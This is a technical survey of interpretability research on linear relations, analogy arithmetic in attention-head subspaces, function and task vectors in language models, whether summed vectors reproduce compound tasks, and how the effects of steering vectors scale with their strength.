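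Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in the newer OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5 percent faithfulness for capitals to 7.5 percent for people's fathers. They could predict much of this spread without using the relation. From prompts of the form "{} is known for", they estimated what the model was likely to produce about each subject, and checked how highly the relation's answer ranked. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. A relation seems easy to decode linearly when its answer is already prominent in the subject's activation.

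They also found relations whose high scores are misleading. When asked where people studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map can match those answers without using any information about the person, just as choosing the nearest neighbor solved plural analogies in word embeddings.

A relation can also be linear despite a low faithfulness score. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes directly on the model's answer probabilities instead of averaging slopes, and found linear relations that the slope method missed. The probe for a sentence's tense matched Llama-3.1-8B closely and Gemma-2-2B much less so. The 48 percent figure may therefore underestimate how many relations are linear, though a probe's success doesn't show that steering would work.

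### Analogies in a subspace

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) returned to the original parallelogram, taking the activations for all four words from the same layer of Llama-2-7b. They suspected that plain activations do badly because they hold much besides meaning, such as spelling, which distorts the offsets.

To isolate the meaning, they used the model's own attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Each head $h$ has a value matrix $V_h$, which reads from the activation, and an output matrix $O_h$, which writes to the residual stream. Their product determines what the head copies from one token to another. Earlier work had identified "concept induction heads", which copy the meanings of words, and "token induction heads", which copy exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues added up the products for the 80 strongest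 concept heads:

$$L = \sum_{h} O_h V_h$$

Multiplying an activation by $L$ keeps mainly the information that those heads would copy. A second matrix, built from token heads, keeps mainly spelling information.

For the analogy "Greece is to Athens as China is to what?", they ran four separate prompts: "She travelled to Athens", "She travelled to Greece", and the same for China and Beijing. They took the activation at the last token of each name, multiplied it by $L$, and computed

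$$L\,h_{\text{Athens}} - L\,h_{\text{Greece}} + L\,h_{\text{China}}$$

The analogy succeeds if "Beijing" is the closest to the result of all the task's words, transformed in the same way. Accuracy was 80 percent with the concept matrix and 47 percent with plain activations. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model was when given five examples.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number in each vector identifies the country, the second is 2 for capitals and 0 for countries, and the third holds information about spelling. Let Greece = (1, 0, 0), Athens = (1, 2, 3), China = (5, 0, 0) and Beijing = (5, 2, −2). Then Athens − Greece + China = (5, 2, 3), which is 3.6 from China and 5 from Beijing, so the nearest word is "China". Without the third number, the result is (5, 2), which matches Beijing exactly.

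With 80 heads, the actual matrix has full rank, so it doesn't remove any direction completely. But Feucht and colleagues could reduce it to its 256 strongest directions out of 4,096 without losing accuracy, so the useful part of the space is much smaller than the whole.

The token matrix works better for grammar. For example, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gives "dancing". Plural nouns work in either subspace, probably because a plural changes both meaning and spelling. Third-person verb forms, such as "searches", work only with the token matrix. A matrix summed over all heads did worse than matrices built from selected heads on most tasks, though not for adverbs, comparatives or superlatives, so the choice of heads usually matters.

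Feucht and colleagues allow the input words as answers, and when the arithmetic fails, it often returns one of them. A rule that ignored the offset would always return the starting word, such as "China", and score zero. However, the candidate answers are only the words in the task, which makes the test much easier than one that uses a full vocabulary. The test also doesn't show that the offset from Greece to Athens works better than one from Greece to Paris, so here too the offset may contribute only a general step from countries to capitals.

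### Parallelograms in the answers

A language model could also produce analogies that form parallelograms without having parallelograms in its activations. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave 846 word analogies to six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and compared the answers with existing human answers. For a large subset of the analogies, 390 participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the answers preserved the relation. Five of the six models scored higher than people on average, by 0.08 to 0.18 points. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answers, because much of it came from the many rare, weak answers people gave.

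Liu and colleagues then asked which rule best accounts for the answers, using GloVe word embeddings rather than the models' activations. For an analogy $A:B::C:D$, the parallelogram rule predicts that $D$ is near $B - A + C$. One heuristic predicts a word similar to $C$. Another predicts a word near $C$ if $A$ is closer to $B$ than to $C$, and near $B$ otherwise.

The heuristics need no consistent offset, yet they did about as well as the parallelogram rule. The parallelogram rule ranked 86 percent of the models' answers in its top 0.1 percent of words, compared with 89 percent for similarity to $C$ and 85 percent for the other heuristic. For people's answers, the figures were 78, 84 and 80 percent. The vocabulary has 2.2 million words, so the top 0.1 percent contains about 2,200. The parallelogram rule's first choice matched only 6.3 percent of the models' answers and 4.8 percent of people's.

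The ratings are the better evidence for parallelograms. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine between $B - A$ and $D - C$, which directly tests whether the offsets are parallel. When the models' answers had more parallel offsets than people's, participants tended to rate them higher (standardized regression coefficient of about 0.2). Greater similarity to $C$ went with a slightly smaller rating advantage.

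Parallel offsets predicted ratings much less well inside the models than in GloVe. The coefficient was 0.193 for GloVe but only 0.033 to 0.094 for activations in the four open models, and it was lower when the model read the whole analogy rather than isolated words. The study therefore supports the parallelogram as an account of which analogies people find good, but offers little evidence that language models compute analogies that way. It used plain activations, though, and Feucht and colleagues' results suggest that offsets might be more regular in a suitable subspace.

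### Why an antonym is not a fixed offset

Capitals and inflections can resist an offset for practical reasons, such as rare facts or irrelevant information in the activation. With antonyms, the obstacle is mathematical. If "cold" is the opposite of "hot", then "hot" is also the opposite of "cold", so a single offset $r$ would have to satisfy

$$v_{\text{hot}} + r = v_{\text{cold}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_{\text{cold}} + r = v_{\text{hot}}$$

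Adding the two equations gives $2r = 0$, so the offset must be zero and "hot" and "cold" must have the same vector. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) raises this objection to offset models of word relations in general, and the objection also applies to synonyms. Feucht and colleagues likewise expected their arithmetic to fail on opposites.

Antonymy is better described as a reflection than as a fixed offset. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) derives, for word embeddings, that within a category an antonym's vector points in the opposite direction from the original word's. If "hot" is at 3 on a temperature scale, "warm" at 1, "cool" at −1 and "cold" at −3, multiplying by −1 turns every word into its opposite, so an affine map captures the relation exactly. However, the offsets from each word to its opposite are −6, −2, 2 and 6, which average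 to zero. A difference-of-means vector would also be zero, because the same four words serve as both the originals and the antonyms.

A word's opposite also depends on the category: the opposite of "mother" is "father" among parents but "daughter" between parent and child. The reflection therefore needs a different center or axis for different categories, and the word alone may not be enough to determine which one applies.

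The proof covers only relations that run in both directions. If a list always goes from the plain word to the negated one, such as from "able" to "unable", a single offset for negation could work for every pair. This may be why GPT-2 Medium showed the same switch from subject to answer for that task as it did for capitals.

The proof also covers only what the sum can equal at the layer where the experimenter computes it. Later layers are nonlinear, so an added vector could still make them compute the opposite of whatever word the prompt contains. A function vector for antonyms can work this way.

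## Adding function vectors to build a compound task

Adding a function vector to a language model's activations makes the model carry out a task, such as giving a word's opposite. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted such vectors for more than 40 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, plurals and translation into French. They then tested whether combining the vectors for simple tasks gives a vector for a compound one.

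### Finding the heads that carry a task

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt (in-context learning). After ten pairs such as "hot" and "cold", it will answer "dark" with "light", although the prompt never mentions opposites. The model must represent the task somewhere between the examples and the answer, and Todd and colleagues searched for that representation.

The first method took a plain average of GPT-J's layer 12 activations at the last token of many antonym prompts. When this average was added to the activation for a new word, with no examples in the prompt, the model gave the right antonym 24.3 percent of the time.

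To get a stronger vector, they turned to the attention heads, which move information from the examples to the last token. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each. The search had four steps:

1. For each task, average every head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that the pairs no longer share a relation, which makes the model much less accurate.
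3. While the model processes a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Average that rise over all tasks and prompts, and keep the heads with the largest averages.

In GPT-J they kept ten of the 448 heads. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_j^{\,t}$$

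Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of ten heads and $\bar{a}_j^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ on prompts for task $t$. The ten heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ.

Todd and colleagues added function vectors at layer 9 to prompts without examples. This raised GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, while adding averaged activations raised it to only 9.5 percent. Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent with function vectors. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly with ten examples in the prompt. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Adding the antonym vector raised the rate at which GPT-J completed "When I think of x, I usually" with the opposite of x from 0 to 61.1 percent.

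A function vector does more than favor a class of words. Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favor the same top 100 words when the model's final matrix decodes them directly. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48.2 percent with the real vector to 4.8 percent with the substitute. For capitals, it fell only from 83.2 to 58.1 percent, so a general push toward capital cities explains part of that vector's success. But the capital vector's effect also depends on the country. For South Africa, it raised the log probability of the first token of "Pretoria" by 4.7 and that of "London" by only 1.3.

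The vectors also have almost no effect when added in the last third of the layers. An offset that acted directly on the output would still work there, so the later layers must be doing part of the task. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a computation rather than performing it. This is how a "next item" vector can make GPT-J answer "Monday" for "Sunday" and "January" for "December", although a fixed offset fails on such cycles, as it does on antonyms.

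### Last-Capital from three simpler tasks

Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One can ask for its first or last country, and either copy the name or give the capital:

| | Copy | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| First | Italy | Rome |
| Last | France | Paris |

Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors for First-Copy, First-Capital and Last-Copy, and computed a vector for the remaining task:

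$$v^{*}_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

This is the arithmetic of "king" minus "man" plus "woman", applied to tasks. It would be exact if each function vector were the sum of one part for the position and one for the operation, because then

$$(\text{last} + \text{copy}) + (\text{first} + \text{capital}) - (\text{first} + \text{copy}) = \text{last} + \text{capital}$$

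Without the subtraction, the sum of Last-Copy and First-Capital would contain both positions and both operations. It would also contain two copies of whatever all function vectors have in common, whereas the full formula keeps exactly one.

Todd and colleagues then added the computed vector to prompts that contained a list but no examples. They compared its accuracy with that of a function vector extracted directly from examples of the compound task, and with that of the unmodified model when the prompt contained ten examples. They did this for eight operations on the last word of a list. The results for GPT-J were:

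| Operation on the last word | Ten examples in prompt | Extracted vector | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Capitalize the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Give the first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |

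The summed vector scored higher than the extracted vector on every operation except French, although the difference for plurals was within the margin of error. It also scored higher than prompting with ten examples for capitals, first letters and companies.

These answers require both parts of the task, since "Rome" and "France" both count as wrong, so a score of 60 percent can't come from one behavior alone. But the table lacks a useful baseline. The last word in the list is also the closest to the answer, so an ordinary country-to-capital vector might produce its capital by default, without Last-Copy. Building First-Capital from the other three vectors would be a harder test, because the model would have to skip the nearest country.

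Surprisingly, a sum can beat a vector extracted from the task it imitates. GPT-J is poor at Last-Capital even with ten examples, so it may represent that task less well than the three simpler ones. Weak representation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J scores 89 percent on past tenses with examples, yet the extracted vector reaches only 18 percent.

In the larger Llama 2 models, the advantage of the sum mostly disappears:

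| Operation on the last word | 13B, examples | 13B, extracted | 13B, sum | 70B, examples | 70B, extracted | 70B, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 53% | 26% | 17% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| Capitalize the word | 94% | 63% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Country to capital | 86% | 73% | 37% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| English to French | 75% | 32% | 12% | 84% | 13% | 17% |
| Present to past tense | 96% | 22% | 24% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
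| Singular to plural | 89% | 43% | 53% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| Give the first letter as a capital | 85% | 89% | 89% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Product to company | 47% | 44% | 60% | 49% | 34% | 34% |

In the 13B model, the sum did better than the extracted vector on four operations and worse on three. Its largest loss was on capitals, where it scored 37 percent and the extracted vector scored 73, even though capitals had been its largest advantage in GPT-J. In the 70B model, the sum never did worse, and the two vectors were within 4 points of each other on seven of the eight operations.

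The 70B results are the best evidence here for additivity, since the sum and the extracted vector have nearly the same effect whether that effect is strong or weak. For French, the sum scores 17 percent and the extracted vector 13 percent, compared with 84 percent for ten examples in the prompt. The poor French result is therefore due at least as much to the function vector for the compound task as to the addition.

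### A sum has no order

Todd and colleagues suggest that these sums may work because the model uses one mechanism to find the word in the list and a separate one to change it, but they don't test this.

Addition is also easier for these tasks because the order of the two steps doesn't matter. Taking the last country and then finding its capital gives "Paris", and so does replacing every country with its capital and then taking the last word. The order doesn't matter for any other operation that treats each word separately, either.

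Order does matter for a task such as "translate into French, then take the first letter", which turns "dog" into "chien" and then "c". Taking the first letter first gives "d", which has no useful translation. But addition gives the same vector for both orders:

$$v_{\text{translate}} + v_{\text{first letter}} = v_{\text{first letter}} + v_{\text{translate}}$$

If one adds this summed vector to the same prompt at the same layer, the model's output can't depend on which order was intended. The conflict is clearer with numbers, where both orders make sense. Adding 10 to 699 and then doubling gives 1,418, while doubling first and then adding 10 gives 1,408, so the same summed vector can't work for both tasks.

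A model might still default to the sensible order and answer "c" for "dog". How likely that is depends partly on how well models compose functions. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested 18 two-step tasks, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish. They gave the models ten examples in each prompt. On questions where Llama 3 3B could do every step separately, it still failed the compound task 20 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the task.

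On a subset of four tasks, this failure rate fell from 72 percent for the 1B Llama 3 model to 39 percent for the 405B one, but it was no lower at 405B than at 70B. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better, with o4-mini failing on 18 percent compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o. So a model that can do both steps can't always chain them, even when examples make the order clear, and a sum of two vectors gives it less information than examples do.

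Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for the intermediate answer inside Llama 3 3B by applying the model's final matrix to its activations at each layer. When the model turned "bogus" into "auténtico", they could usually find the English antonym, "authentic", before the Spanish word appeared. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. The model tended to skip the intermediate answer when a fixed offset from the input word's embedding to the final answer's output vector fitted the task well. Across tasks, how well that offset fitted accounted for 65 percent of the variance in how visible the intermediate answer was.

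This matters for sums because a "person to birth year" vector needs a person as input. If the model gets the compound task right without ever computing the director, adding vectors for the two steps may not reproduce how it does so. However, the method can miss an intermediate answer that the model stores in a different form, so finding no trace of the director doesn't prove that the model skipped that step.

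An experimenter could specify the order of the two tasks in another way, for example by adding their vectors at different layers or tokens. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* that models themselves separate successive tasks by position. The study used task vectors, which Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced in 2023. A task vector is the whole middle-layer activation at the last token of a prompt with examples. It usually replaces the matching activation in a new prompt, whereas a function vector is added to it.

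Li and colleagues gave three Gemma 3 models prompts that called for a different task on each of several words. The task vector from the token just before the answer restored only the first task. Vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas between the answers, though overwriting the commas alone didn't restore the full ability. When the prompt repeated one task on three words, a single vector was often enough for the whole answer. Even though none of the different tasks used another's output, the models didn't encode them all in one vector at the start.

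### A task vector as one blended example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, proposed an account of what a task vector contains. Suppose a prompt reads "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", and we take the activation at the last arrow. They conjecture that it acts as a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the real ones. If the examples have inputs $x_i$, outputs $y_i$ and weights $\beta_i$, the blended example is

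$$\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

They derived this form for simplified transformers with linear attention, trained on regression problems in which a hidden matrix $W$ turns each $x_i$ into $y_i$. A single attention layer at its optimum estimates $W$ by adding up the products $y_i x_i^\top$, apart from a constant. If the blended example is all it has, the prediction for a new input $x$ is proportional to

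$$\bar{y}\,\bar{x}^\top x = (\bar{x}\cdot x)\,\bar{y}$$

The matrix $\bar{y}\bar{x}^\top$ has rank one, which means that every output is a multiple of a single vector, here $\bar{y}$.

A matrix like this can swap two vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites. Suppose it turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$. Since both outputs are multiples of the same vector, $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix to both sides gives $x = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1.

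To test the prediction, Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their inverses. In "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the right answer is "d", because each letter changes to the other case. They compared task vectors with ordinary prompting in Llama-7B, using ten examples:

| Task | Task vector, forward | Task vector, reverse | Task vector, both directions mixed | Examples in prompt, both directions mixed |
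|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English to French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| English to Italian | 78% | 74% | 47% | 70% |
| English to Spanish | 88% | 75% | 43% | 64% |
| "go" to "going" | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| "go" to "went" | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| "go" to "gone" | 82% | 65% | 33% | 55% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| Copy | | | 98% | 100% |
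| Antonym | | | 73% | 83% |

The algebra allows both exceptions, because copying keeps the vector the same and antonyms can be exact opposites within a category. Letter case is the clearest failure, since ordinary prompting is perfect while the task vector gets the letter right but not its case. The other rows are weaker evidence because mixing the directions also hurts ordinary prompting, which scores only 52 percent on "go" and "went".

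The rank-one limit can't hold literally for the whole model. A rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of one vector, so it couldn't turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals either, but the model does this with 91 percent accuracy when given the task vector. The model must already be able to capitalize letters, so the vector only has to specify the task. The limit makes more sense as a limit on what the vector can specify. If we blend "a → A" with "B → b", each side of the blended example contains both cases, so the direction of the change is lost.

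Using several vectors without adding them together helps a little. In Llama-13B, Dong and colleagues replaced the activation at each arrow in a short prompt with a separate task vector. With four examples in the prompt, accuracy on the mixed-direction tasks was 72.5 percent, compared with 70.4 percent for a single vector at the last arrow and 67.2 percent for the plain prompt.

If the conjecture is right and each task vector is a blend of examples, then the sum of two task vectors is a blend of examples from both tasks. Adding the vector for antonyms to the one for Spanish would mix examples like "hot → cold" with examples like "hot → caliente", but the mixture would contain none like "hot → frío". We should therefore expect the model to sometimes do one task and sometimes the other, rather than do both in sequence.

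### Several tasks at once

Models do behave this way when the prompt itself mixes tasks. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, wrote prompts in which some examples gave a country's capital, some gave its continent, and some repeated its name in capital letters. There were 20 examples of each, in random order. GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B then spread their probability over the answers to several tasks. Xiong and colleagues describe the result roughly as a weighted average:

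$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output}\mid\text{task, prompt})\,P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})$$

The weights were unequal even though each task had the same share of examples. GPT-3.5 gave much more probability to capitals than to the other answers. When the tasks were to add numbers and write the result in different forms, Llama-3 gave more probability to digits than to words. When the tasks asked for the first or last letter of a word, all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter.

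Calibration was better in a small GPT-2 model that Xiong and colleagues trained from scratch. In training, each prompt contained examples of only one task, such as retrieving the second character of a string. When a prompt mixed two such tasks evenly, the model split its probability about evenly between the two answers. A model can therefore perform two tasks at once without being trained on mixed prompts.

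They also report that a weighted average of two task vectors, with positive weights that sum to one, can reproduce this split. In a sense the combined vector induces both behaviors, because it makes both answers likely. But the model outputs only one, either "Paris" or "Europe", and never an answer that satisfies both tasks. The two tasks compete because each determines the whole answer, whereas the parts of the Last-Capital sum settle different aspects of it, namely which country to use and what to say about it.

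It isn't always obvious in advance whether two tasks will compete. Antonym changes a word's meaning and Spanish changes its language, so one answer can satisfy both. But the antonym examples also keep the word in English, and the Spanish examples keep its meaning, so each set fixes what the other changes. The formula for Last-Capital removes this kind of conflict by subtracting First-Copy, while a plain sum leaves it in place.

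### Sums of visual subtasks

Plain sums can succeed when the subtasks concern different properties of an object. Shi, Wei and Inoue tested this in models that take images as well as text (*On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). They extracted a task vector for each property, such as color, shape or size, from prompts with three examples. They added two of these vectors to the activation for a question about both properties, and compared the result with a single vector extracted from examples of the two-property task. The images came from CLEVR, a set of artificial scenes with simple objects, and GQA, a set of real photographs.

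The scores below are averages over their two-property tasks:

| Model | Images | Tasks | Examples in prompt | Vector for the pair | Sum of two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B | CLEVR | 10 | 74% | 69% | 67% |
| IDEFICS-8B | GQA | 3 | 71% | 62% | 65% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLEVR | 5 | 69% | 42% | 20% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA | 3 | 68% | 61% | 65% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | CLEVR | 5 | 56% | 64% | 21% |
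| Qwen2-VL-7B | GQA | 3 | 66% | 63% | 60% |

In IDEFICS, the sum matched the directly extracted vector on average, but the two differed widely on some tasks. For color and material, the sum scored 90 percent and the extracted vector 72 percent, while for shape and color the sum scored 76 percent and the extracted vector 97 percent. The choice of properties matters, since sums of randomly chosen subtask vectors scored only 39 percent on CLEVR.

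Sums of three vectors gave similar results. Shi and colleagues report that the sum for color, size and material scored 96 percent, compared with 86 percent for the extracted vector. For shape, color and position, the sum scored 52 percent and the extracted vector scored 77 percent.

On CLEVR, the results for the other two models don't support the general claim. In Qwen2-VL, the sum fell far short of the extracted vector on all five tasks. In LLaVA, the extracted vector failed on three tasks, so the sum had no working vector to approximate. On the remaining two tasks, the extracted vector scored 81 and 95 percent, while the sum scored 22 and 27 percent.

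These failures are surprising because the summed vectors looked similar to the extracted ones. In Qwen2-VL, Shi and colleagues found cosines of 0.85 to 0.90 between the two, higher than the 0.74 to 0.83 in IDEFICS, where the sums worked. Much of this similarity isn't specific to the task, since random sums in Qwen2-VL also had cosines of 0.76 to 0.80. Task vectors are whole activations, so they contain much that is unrelated to the properties in question.

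The length of the summed vector may contribute to the failures. Cosine similarity doesn't measure length, and two vectors that point in nearly the same direction have a sum almost twice as long as either. A plain sum therefore adds their common content twice and may push the model much harder than one task vector would. Averaging the vectors instead would show whether this explains the failures.

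### When one part has no working vector

A sum also depends on having a good vector for each part. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, studied two skills needed to understand a sentence such as "I do not call customer service often". A reader has to find the negating word ("not") and its scope, the words it negates ("call customer service often").

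They extracted function vectors and task vectors for each skill in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, and tested them on sentences that the models handled correctly with ten examples. The vectors for finding the negating word restored about 90 percent of the correct answers in GPT-J and 80 percent in Qwen3-4B. The vectors for scope restored between 0 and 50 percent, depending on the model, the type of vector and the format of the answer. Qwen3-4B could bracket the scope in 69.8 percent of all test sentences when it had examples, so inability to do the task doesn't fully explain the weak results.

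Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the function vector for scope was unreliable because extracting several words may be a hard task to recognize from examples, or because the models may not grasp scope from examples at all. They didn't try adding the vectors, but without a reliable vector for scope, a sum of the two is unlikely to work. On the scope tasks, overwriting the activation with a task vector worked better than adding a function vector, perhaps because overwriting also removes what earlier layers had computed. Overwriting is hard to extend to two behaviors, because the second task vector would erase the first.

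## Scaling one vector: where the effect stays proportional

Doubling a steering vector is the same as adding it to itself, so it is the simplest sum one can test. If we set $b = a$ in the interaction term, we get

$$I = g(h+2a) - 2g(h+a) + g(h)$$

This is zero only when doubling the vector exactly doubles its effect. A response that fails this test can't be additive in general. Scaling also matters when two different vectors point in similar directions, as the task vectors in Qwen2-VL probably did, because adding them is nearly the same as doubling one of them.

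### Why small vectors have proportional effects

Let $g$ be the logit of one token, and let $\nabla g$ be its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each coordinate of the activation. For a smooth function, a Taylor expansion gives

$$g(h+\alpha v) = g(h) + \alpha\,\nabla g\cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top H v + \dots$$

where $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives. The first-order approximation keeps only $\alpha\,\nabla g\cdot v$ as the effect of steering. This effect doubles when $\alpha$ doubles, and the effects of two vectors add because $\nabla g\cdot(a+b) = \nabla g\cdot a + \nabla g\cdot b$. The error grows with the square of the vector's length, so as a share of the effect, it grows in proportion to the length.

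*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) derives this for the type of MLP block used in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The block computes two lists of numbers from the activation, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The multiplication alone produces an error that grows with the square of the steering vector's length. Suppose two matching entries are 2 and 3, and a steering vector raises each by 0.1. Their product rises from 6 to 6.51, while the first-order approximation gives 6.5. A vector ten times as long raises the product to 3 × 4 = 12, while the approximation gives 11. The error grows from 0.01 to 1, or from 2 percent of the effect to 17 percent.

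The derivation doesn't establish how long a vector can be before the error matters, because that depends on $H$, which differs between models, layers and prompts. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses the same approximation to choose which properties of a vector might predict its side effects, but calls it "motivational only" and relies on experiments for the predictions.

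### The same push in log-odds and in probability

Suppose the log-odds of some answer start at −4 and rise by exactly 3 for each unit of steering strength.

| Strength | Log-odds | Probability | Gain from the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | |
| 1 | −1 | 26.9% | 25 points |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 61 points |
| 3 | 5 | 99.3% | 11 points |

The effect is proportional in log-odds but not in probability. If two different vectors each add 3 to the log-odds, applying one gives a probability of 26.9 percent and applying both gives 88.1 percent, the same figures as for one vector at single and double strength.

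The curve from log-odds to probability is a sigmoid, an S-shape whose slope at probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$. The slope is 0.018 at the start of this example and 0.25 at 50 percent, so the same small change in log-odds changes the probability 14 times as much in the middle. The curve is nearly straight around the middle, staying within two percentage points of a straight line between log-odds of −1 and 1.

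A straight line fitted to nine evenly spaced points on the whole sigmoid, from 1.8 to 98.2 percent, still has an $R^2$ of 0.96, so a high $R^2$ is weak evidence of proportionality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward five moral concerns and fitted a line to the response to each. The $R^2$ values were above 0.97 for care, fairness and sanctity, and at least 0.90 for all five. The effects clearly rose steadily with strength, but a sigmoidal response could produce similar $R^2$ values.

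### A model with exactly linear logits

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what should happen as the vector's strength grows, using a model simple enough for exact proofs. Its vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one per concept, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one group, and every token is more likely after a context from its own group. The model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a single matrix to get the logits. It has no layers or normalization. The researchers assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data perfectly.

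The steering vector is a difference of means. Let $M(z)$ be the average log probability of token $z$ after contexts with the target concept, minus its average log probability after contexts without it. Adding $\alpha v$ raises the logit of $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, apart from a constant that all tokens share. The steered probability is therefore

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

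and its logarithm changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \bar{M}_\alpha$$

where $\bar{M}_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As the strength grows, probability moves to tokens with a high $M$, so this average rises. A token becomes more likely until the average passes its own $M$, and less likely after that. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest $M$, which keep getting more likely, and those with the lowest $M$, which keep getting less likely.

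Here is an example with invented numbers. Let "joyful" have $M = 2$, "happy" $M = 1$ and "table" $M = -1$.

| Strength | "joyful" | "happy" | "table" | Either joy word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 49% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 9% | 91% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | 1% | 99% |
| 4 | 86% | 14% | 0.05% | 99.95% |

"Happy" peaks near strength 2 even though it is a joy word, because "joyful" overtakes it. The last column, the probability of the concept as a whole, never falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that it follows a sigmoid once the strength axis is suitably stretched. The stretching matters for additivity because the log-odds of a behavior that several tokens can express are not linear in the strength, even when every logit is exactly linear. In this example, the log-odds of getting either joy word rise by 2.2 from strength 0 to 1 and by 2.8 from strength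 3 to 4.

Tokens outside the target concept always peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. This leaves a range of strengths at which the model favors the concept but still chooses among several words. The strengths at which tokens peak depend on the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt.

Another theorem concerns the cost of steering, measured by cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. For one context, steering changes it by

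$$\log\sum_{z} p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)} - \alpha\sum_z p(z)M(z) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(M)$$

The terms proportional to $\alpha$ cancel because a perfectly trained model already minimizes the loss. The loss is therefore approximately quadratic in $\alpha$ near zero, and steering in either direction makes the model worse at predicting its training text. Doubling the strength doubles the effect on the log-odds between two tokens but quadruples the increase in loss. For two vectors, the increases in loss add if their values of $M$ are uncorrelated, and the combined increase is larger than their sum if both vectors favor the same tokens.

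### Very strong steering and tests on eleven models

In a real transformer, the effect can't stay proportional forever. Suppose we add $\alpha v$ to every token's activation at some middle layer. The activation after the last layer is then

$$h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ contains everything that later layers add in response. These layers read a normalized activation, so their outputs stay bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes. At some point $\alpha v$ outweighs everything else. The model then normalizes this activation too, which removes its length and leaves only the direction of $v$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach the ones the model would compute from the normalized steering vector alone. The prompt no longer has any influence, and further increases in strength change nothing.

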